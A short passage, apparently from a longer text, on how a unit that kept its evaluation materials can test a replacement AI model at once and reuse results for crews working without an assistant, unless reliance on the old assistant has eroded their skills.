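A unit that has kept those materials can start testing the new model at once. It can also reuse its results for crews working without an assistant, since those results don't depend on any supplier, unless long reliance on the old assistant has made the crews worse at working without one.
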